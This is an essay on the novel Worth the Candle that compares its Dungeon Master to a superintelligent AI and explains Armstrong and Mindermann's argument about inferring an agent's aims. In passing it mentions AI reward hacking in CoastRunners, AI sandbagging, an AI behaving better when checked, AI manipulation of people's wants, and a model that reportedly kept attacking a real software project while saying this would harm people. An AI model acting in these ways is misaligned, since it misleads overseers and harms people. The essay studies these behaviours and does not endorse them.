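Her choice can still be defended as a bet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that losing rune magic would kill ten million people, and that a god could save ten billion from the hells. Suppose also that Amaryllis sees a one in ten chance that the Dungeon Master's suggestion is true and, if it is, the same chance that the party will succeed. The chance of both is one in a hundred, so on average the plan would save a hundred million people, ten times as many as it would kill.

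This reasoning has a flaw that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If even a tiny chance of a big enough reward outweighs any sacrifice, anyone could get Amaryllis to do anything by promising her a big enough reward. Her best defence is that she has some real evidence, since she has seen Juniper's powers and his impossible knowledge of Aerb, and has gained a power of her own as his companion. But this evidence mainly shows that Juniper is connected to some very powerful being, and much less about whether that being keeps his promises.

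She also had poor alternatives. The Void Beast was approaching, and the only other hope she could think of was that Juniper would escape by himself. I think the gamble was reasonable if her estimates were roughly right, but she made it on behalf of many people and told only a few she trusted. The mages who stood to lose their magic had no say.

### Juniper as a god

Juniper reaches the end and becomes a god, so the Dungeon Master's suggestion turns out to be true. In the unsigned story, Juniper first freezes the world and spends an enormous amount of time planning. He wakes some people to ask their advice, and also consults avatars of his companions. Then he makes a copy of himself without a god's memories and sends it back to live among his friends. A vast intelligence called the Authority runs the new world through personal assistants.

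The novel's epilogues show what life there is like. In *Epilogue 4*, Valencia's daughter is reading about the past and wants to know why people were hurt. "But why did god do that?" the girl asks, which is the question Juniper asked the Dungeon Master. Valencia can tell her that it happened "before god", because the god the girl knows is Juniper. Under him, children cannot drown and nobody suffers illness or injury against their will.

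People can choose among many heavens, some close to ordinary life and others with almost no physical limits. Visitors need permission to enter someone's home. Valencia's other daughter, Amy, has asked to be able to feel pain, and the Authority has allowed it at a very low level. The Juniper who lives among his friends dislikes this and thinks she is too young, so the Authority evidently does not just enforce his personal tastes.

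In *Epilogue 7*, people can also edit their own minds, and some remove anger or envy. The novel's sentient house, Bethel, finds this much freedom paralyzing. She distrusts the assistants and has not let them into her mind. They leave her alone, though she once assaulted Juniper and might have expected worse from him. When Arthur refused to play the hero, trouble followed him until he gave in, but Bethel can refuse the new god's help without punishment. This makes it easier to believe that people who accept his help do so because they trust him.

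There are still rules that nobody can opt out of. People may not speed up time for themselves to get ahead of others, and would-be parents need the Authority's approval. Most people also never agreed to the change. *my favorite depiction of utopia*, a reader's adaptation of the epilogue with some details altered, opens with a farmer who learns that the world ended ten minutes ago. An assistant asks permission before healing his knee and tells him he can keep his land, but his life's work is suddenly worthless. One commenter called the story horror, and another complained that this power talks about consent but would stay in charge whatever anyone said. Someone replied that they had been subject to power all their life, and that what mattered was whether it was moral.

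The commenters who objected are right that Juniper imposed the new order. But he gave people far more ways to refuse its benefits than the Dungeon Master gave him, and the damned would have stayed under torture while he waited for everybody to agree.

### Whether the ending justified the trust

The good ending is strong evidence that the Dungeon Master was not simply a deceiver. A liar might have offered godhood to keep Juniper playing, but would have had little reason to hand it over. The ending is weaker evidence that he cared about people, because someone who wanted an entertaining story might also have liked a happy ending.

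The Dungeon Master also deserves only part of the credit, because Juniper was the one who used the power to end the suffering. If the Dungeon Master made Juniper and knew what he would do, he deserves some praise for choosing him, but he could have ended the suffering himself at the beginning. Perhaps Juniper had to go through all of it to become a good god. That would explain some of Juniper's hardships, but it would hardly explain why people he never met were tortured for centuries.

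The ending also doesn't change what the characters knew earlier, just as winning a long-shot bet doesn't show that the bet was wise. Juniper and Amaryllis had some reason to think the Dungeon Master might keep his word, and with so much at stake this may have been enough to act on, but they had much less reason to think he was good.

Amaryllis half admits this over breakfast in the unsigned story. She says that another version of herself with the same facts could have chosen differently, and that her love for Juniper may have influenced her. The assistants could examine her memories and tell her whether her reasoning was sound, but she doesn't want them to, because she is afraid of learning that she "made the wrong decisions but was rewarded for it".

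## Does he resemble a superintelligent AI?

A superintelligent AI would far outperform people at almost every kind of thinking. If the Dungeon Master resembled one, Wales's readers would be well placed to notice. Call to Reason's undated review *Worth the Candle* places Wales among the writers who came out of the community around *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan fiction by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning about the dangers of AI. Wales also published an essay on AI art on his website in 2022.

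But there is little evidence that readers compare the Dungeon Master to a superintelligent AI. Call to Reason and Variegations both review the novel at some length without mentioning AI. The comparison therefore has to be judged by the argument for it, and other comparisons fit the novel at least as well.

### The author, God and grief

The Dungeon Master has the powers of an author, so he may stand for Wales. Reviewers tend to identify Wales with Juniper instead. Call to Reason regards Juniper's unpleasant early behaviour as a kind of apology from Wales, and TV Tropes reports that the real people behind Juniper's Kansas friends would probably recognise themselves. But both identifications can be true. If Juniper is partly Wales as a teenager, the Dungeon Master could be partly Wales as an adult, looking back on Juniper's games, which is close to the theory in Amaryllis's letter. That would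 also explain why the Dungeon Master closes loopholes that would end the plot early. According to TV Tropes, Wales keeps quiet about how much of himself he put into Juniper.

The novel is also about grief. According to Wales's blurb, quoted in Variegations, the answer Juniper may have most reason to fear is that Aerb reflects the sort of person he used to be. TV Tropes matches villains to his flaws, with Bethel, the sentient house, representing his desire for power over others, Doris Finch his inability to stop hurting himself, and Fel Seed his urge to lash out. Juniper reaches most of these villains only after he has overcome the flaw they represent. This order suggests that the Dungeon Master is leading a bereaved boy through his own faults at a pace he can manage. It fits a wish to entertain less well, because the fights would have been tenser if Juniper still had those flaws.

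The Dungeon Master resembles a god because he made the world and its people and presumably decided what happens to the dead. He is more like the creator in Gnosticism, a group of ancient religious movements, than the God of the major religions, whom believers hold to be perfectly good. Many Gnostics blamed the faults of the material world on a lesser god who had made it badly.

The Dungeon Master can still be compared to an AI. Wales's life and grief may explain why he wrote the Dungeon Master as he did, but they don't help the characters deal with a being who has so much power over them. In that respect, the characters may be in a similar position to people living alongside a superintelligent AI.

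### The Fel Seed theory

An anonymous, undated entry on TV Tropes' *WMG / Worth the Candle*, a page of guesses by readers, proposes that the Dungeon Master is really the villain Fel Seed. The entry predicts how the novel will end, so it probably predates the last chapters, which came out in August 2021.

In this theory, Arthur is dying or in a coma on Earth, and has somehow created Aerb from his memories of Juniper's games. Fel Seed is a parasite that got into Aerb and is now stuck in an exclusion zone. Arthur stole the key it needs to escape and is trapped in a tunnel beneath its territory, because Fel Seed will take the key if he comes out. So Fel Seed builds a false Juniper from Arthur's memories and sends that Juniper on adventures, to make Arthur believe a godlike friend is coming to save him. The Dungeon Master is another of Fel Seed's disguises, and he is bluffing about much of his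 power. He knows when an exclusion has happened, but he doesn't control exclusions.

The ending counts heavily against this theory, which predicts that Juniper and Arthur will see through the trick and that Juniper will turn on his creator. In the novel, Juniper instead becomes a god, as the Dungeon Master had suggested he might. A parasite trapped in its own zone probably could not have given him that power. The promise that Grak will keep his barrier magic if it is ever excluded is weaker evidence, because the Dungeon Master could have been bluffing.

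Still, the theory raises the question of whether the Dungeon Master is as powerful as he seems. The characters argue about what he wants but mostly take his power for granted. Someone who controlled only the game layer and had very good information might look all-powerful to Juniper. The answer also affects how they should judge him for leaving the hells open, which is a choice only if he has the power to close them. Researchers who test AI systems tend to worry about the opposite bluff, in which a system performs below its ability so that people underestimate it.

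### Power, aims and evidence

The Dungeon Master's advantage over the characters is greater than any AI's would be over people. A superintelligent AI would still need chips and electricity, and it would have to obey the laws of physics, while the Dungeon Master can write his own. But the weaker side might not notice much difference. Juniper beat the Dungeon Master's body to death and it changed nothing. Destroying one copy of an AI running in many places would also change little.

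His aims are also unclear, even to readers. Call to Reason finds him seemingly hostile because he appears to punish the party every time they win something, and the reviewer can't understand why they don't just give up. The same review allows that many of the encounters could be lessons meant for Juniper. A reader who has finished the story has seen more of the Dungeon Master's conduct than any one character has, and can still be unsure whether he is hostile or teaching Juniper.

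The Dungeon Master can shape the evidence about himself because he controls everything the characters see. An AI could do something similar with much less control if it recognized when people were checking its behaviour and behaved better then.

### Telling wants from mistakes

An agent's aims can be hard to infer even if it hides nothing. A student who fails an exam may have wanted to pass but studied badly, or may have wanted to fail. To infer which she wanted, an observer has to assume something about how good she is at getting what she wants.

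Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put this problem into mathematical form. They were thinking of AI systems that learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent whose rationality is unknown. It uses three objects:

- The policy, π, is what the agent does in every possible situation.
- The reward function, R, represents what the agent wants. It gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1.
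- The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the agent's skill, bias and error.

The planner p maps the reward R to the policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer sees only the policy and has to infer the planner and the reward from it.

Suppose the Dungeon Master's whole policy is to close every loophole Juniper finds. At least three combinations of reward and planner produce this policy.

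| What he wants | Score for closing it | Score for leaving it | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hard game | 1 | 0 | He takes the action with the highest score |
| An easy life for Juniper | −1 | 0 | He takes the action with the lowest score |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | He closes loopholes whatever the scores are |

In the first row he is competent, in the second he always does the opposite of what he wants, and in the third he follows a rule blindly. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is some planner that turns that reward function into that behaviour. Further observation does not help, because they already assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

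Nobody would take the second row seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, does not rule out such odd explanations. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could write it out.

The proof has two steps. First, a program can generate the behaviour from any planner and reward that fit it, by applying the planner to the reward. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. Second, a program that is given the behaviour can construct each row of the table with a few short instructions. For the first row, it scores whatever the agent does as 1 and everything else as 0. All three rows are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

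A similar argument shows that simplicity cannot distinguish an agent's aims from their opposite. If an explanation fits the agent's behaviour, so does one that reverses the sign of every reward and has the planner reverse the signs back before it chooses. The second explanation is only slightly longer as a program. By this measure, a Dungeon Master who skilfully pursues Juniper's happiness is about as simple as one who wants him miserable and fails every time.

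These proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which steps such as reversing a sign are short. Someone could rig a language so that the true explanation was a single character long, but only if they already knew that explanation.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that a sensible explanation of human behaviour is more complex than the silly ones, so that Occam's razor would count against it. A sensible explanation would have to specify how strong each of a person's biases is, and people disagree about what counts as a bias, sometimes even with their own earlier answers. If a person's behaviour really does come from a planner and a reward, describing those two may be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. But that would only make the sensible explanation as simple as the silly ones, and Occam's razor would still give no reason to prefer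 it.

People nevertheless infer each other's aims fairly well. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly, and that they could not have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann think AI systems would need such assumptions too. They cite *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, then under review, as a promising first attempt. Its method starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

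The characters could make a similar assumption about the Dungeon Master. Anyone able to build a universe is probably good at getting what he wants, so they could rule out the second row. This seems reasonable, as it would for a superintelligent AI, but they would still have to choose among all the motives a competent Dungeon Master might have.

Armstrong and Mindermann also consider agents that change the wants they are supposed to be learning. A system might show people manipulative advertisements, see them buy the products, and conclude that they really like what they bought. Armstrong and Mindermann test for this sort of interference by asking whether the person now acts badly by the standard of what he really wants. By that test, the pleasure Juniper gets from each new level is interference, since it tempts him to throw away things he cares about. His attraction to Amaryllis is harder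 to judge. If the Dungeon Master created both of them, Juniper may never have had any other preference for the attraction to override. An AI that advised millions of people could influence them as the levels influence Juniper, but they would be adults who already had wants of their own.

### Where the comparison fails

Inferring the Dungeon Master's aims requires shared assumptions, so it matters that he seems to have a humanlike mind. He makes jokes, he got irritated with Juniper, and he apparently cares whether a game is any good. If he is that sort of person, Juniper and Amaryllis can reasonably judge him by what they know of people. They would have less reason to judge an AI this way. Language models also joke and sound friendly, but they learned to do so from human writing, and something can learn to talk like people without acquiring their motives. The Dungeon Master's manner could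 also be misleading, but a human novelist invented him for human readers, so people can probably understand his motives.

The other large difference is that people build AI systems, while nobody on Aerb built the Dungeon Master. Developers choose what to reward a system for during training, and can train it again if they dislike the result. They can test it in artificial situations. They can also look inside it, which may help where its behaviour is ambiguous.

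An appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper illustrates this with a poker player, Alice, who has a full house that only four tens can beat. Her opponent, Bob, has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. Perhaps she wants to win, and has calculated from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. She makes the same move either way, but anyone who could read her thoughts as a program could tell which she wanted by checking whether her decision depended on the cards or on Bob's behaviour.

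They would first have to know what the parts of the program stood for. Armstrong and Mindermann's version labels its parts, but a brain has no such labels, and neither does a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems.

Asking the system is easier but may mislead. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation for the UK AI Security Institute. The model often kept attacking even where, when asked separately, it said the attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models they tested showed this gap between what they said and what they did.

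Juniper can ask the Dungeon Master questions too, but he can't repeat a scene with one detail changed to see whether the Dungeon Master's conduct matches his answers.

Developers have these advantages only while they control the system. The Dungeon Master already rules Aerb when Juniper arrives, so he is more like an AI that has taken over the world than one still in a laboratory. He is an odd fit even for that kind of AI, and the Authority, which runs Juniper's new world, looks much more like one.

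### Juniper as the AI

In some ways the comparison works better in reverse, with Juniper as the AI and the Dungeon Master as its developer. The Dungeon Master says he created Juniper. He put Juniper in an environment full of tests, gave him a score, and attached pleasure to success and a penalty to cowardice. Developers use a similar method, reinforcement learning, in which a system repeatedly tries things and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward.

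Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI system that was supposed to learn the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. It found that it could get a high score by crashing round in circles, and never finished the course. Juniper's tattoo trick likewise kept him safe without the fights he was supposed to win, and the exclusion that followed looks like a developer's bug fix.

If this is right, Juniper's problem is harder than a developer's, because he has to decide whether to trust the one who made him, while a developer is judging a system that they made and can examine. This reading also gives the Dungeon Master a plausible motive for putting Juniper under pressure, since someone who meant to hand over a god's powers would first want to see how the candidate behaved. But a careful developer would run such tests where they could not hurt anyone, and Juniper's trials took place on Aerb, a world full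 of people.
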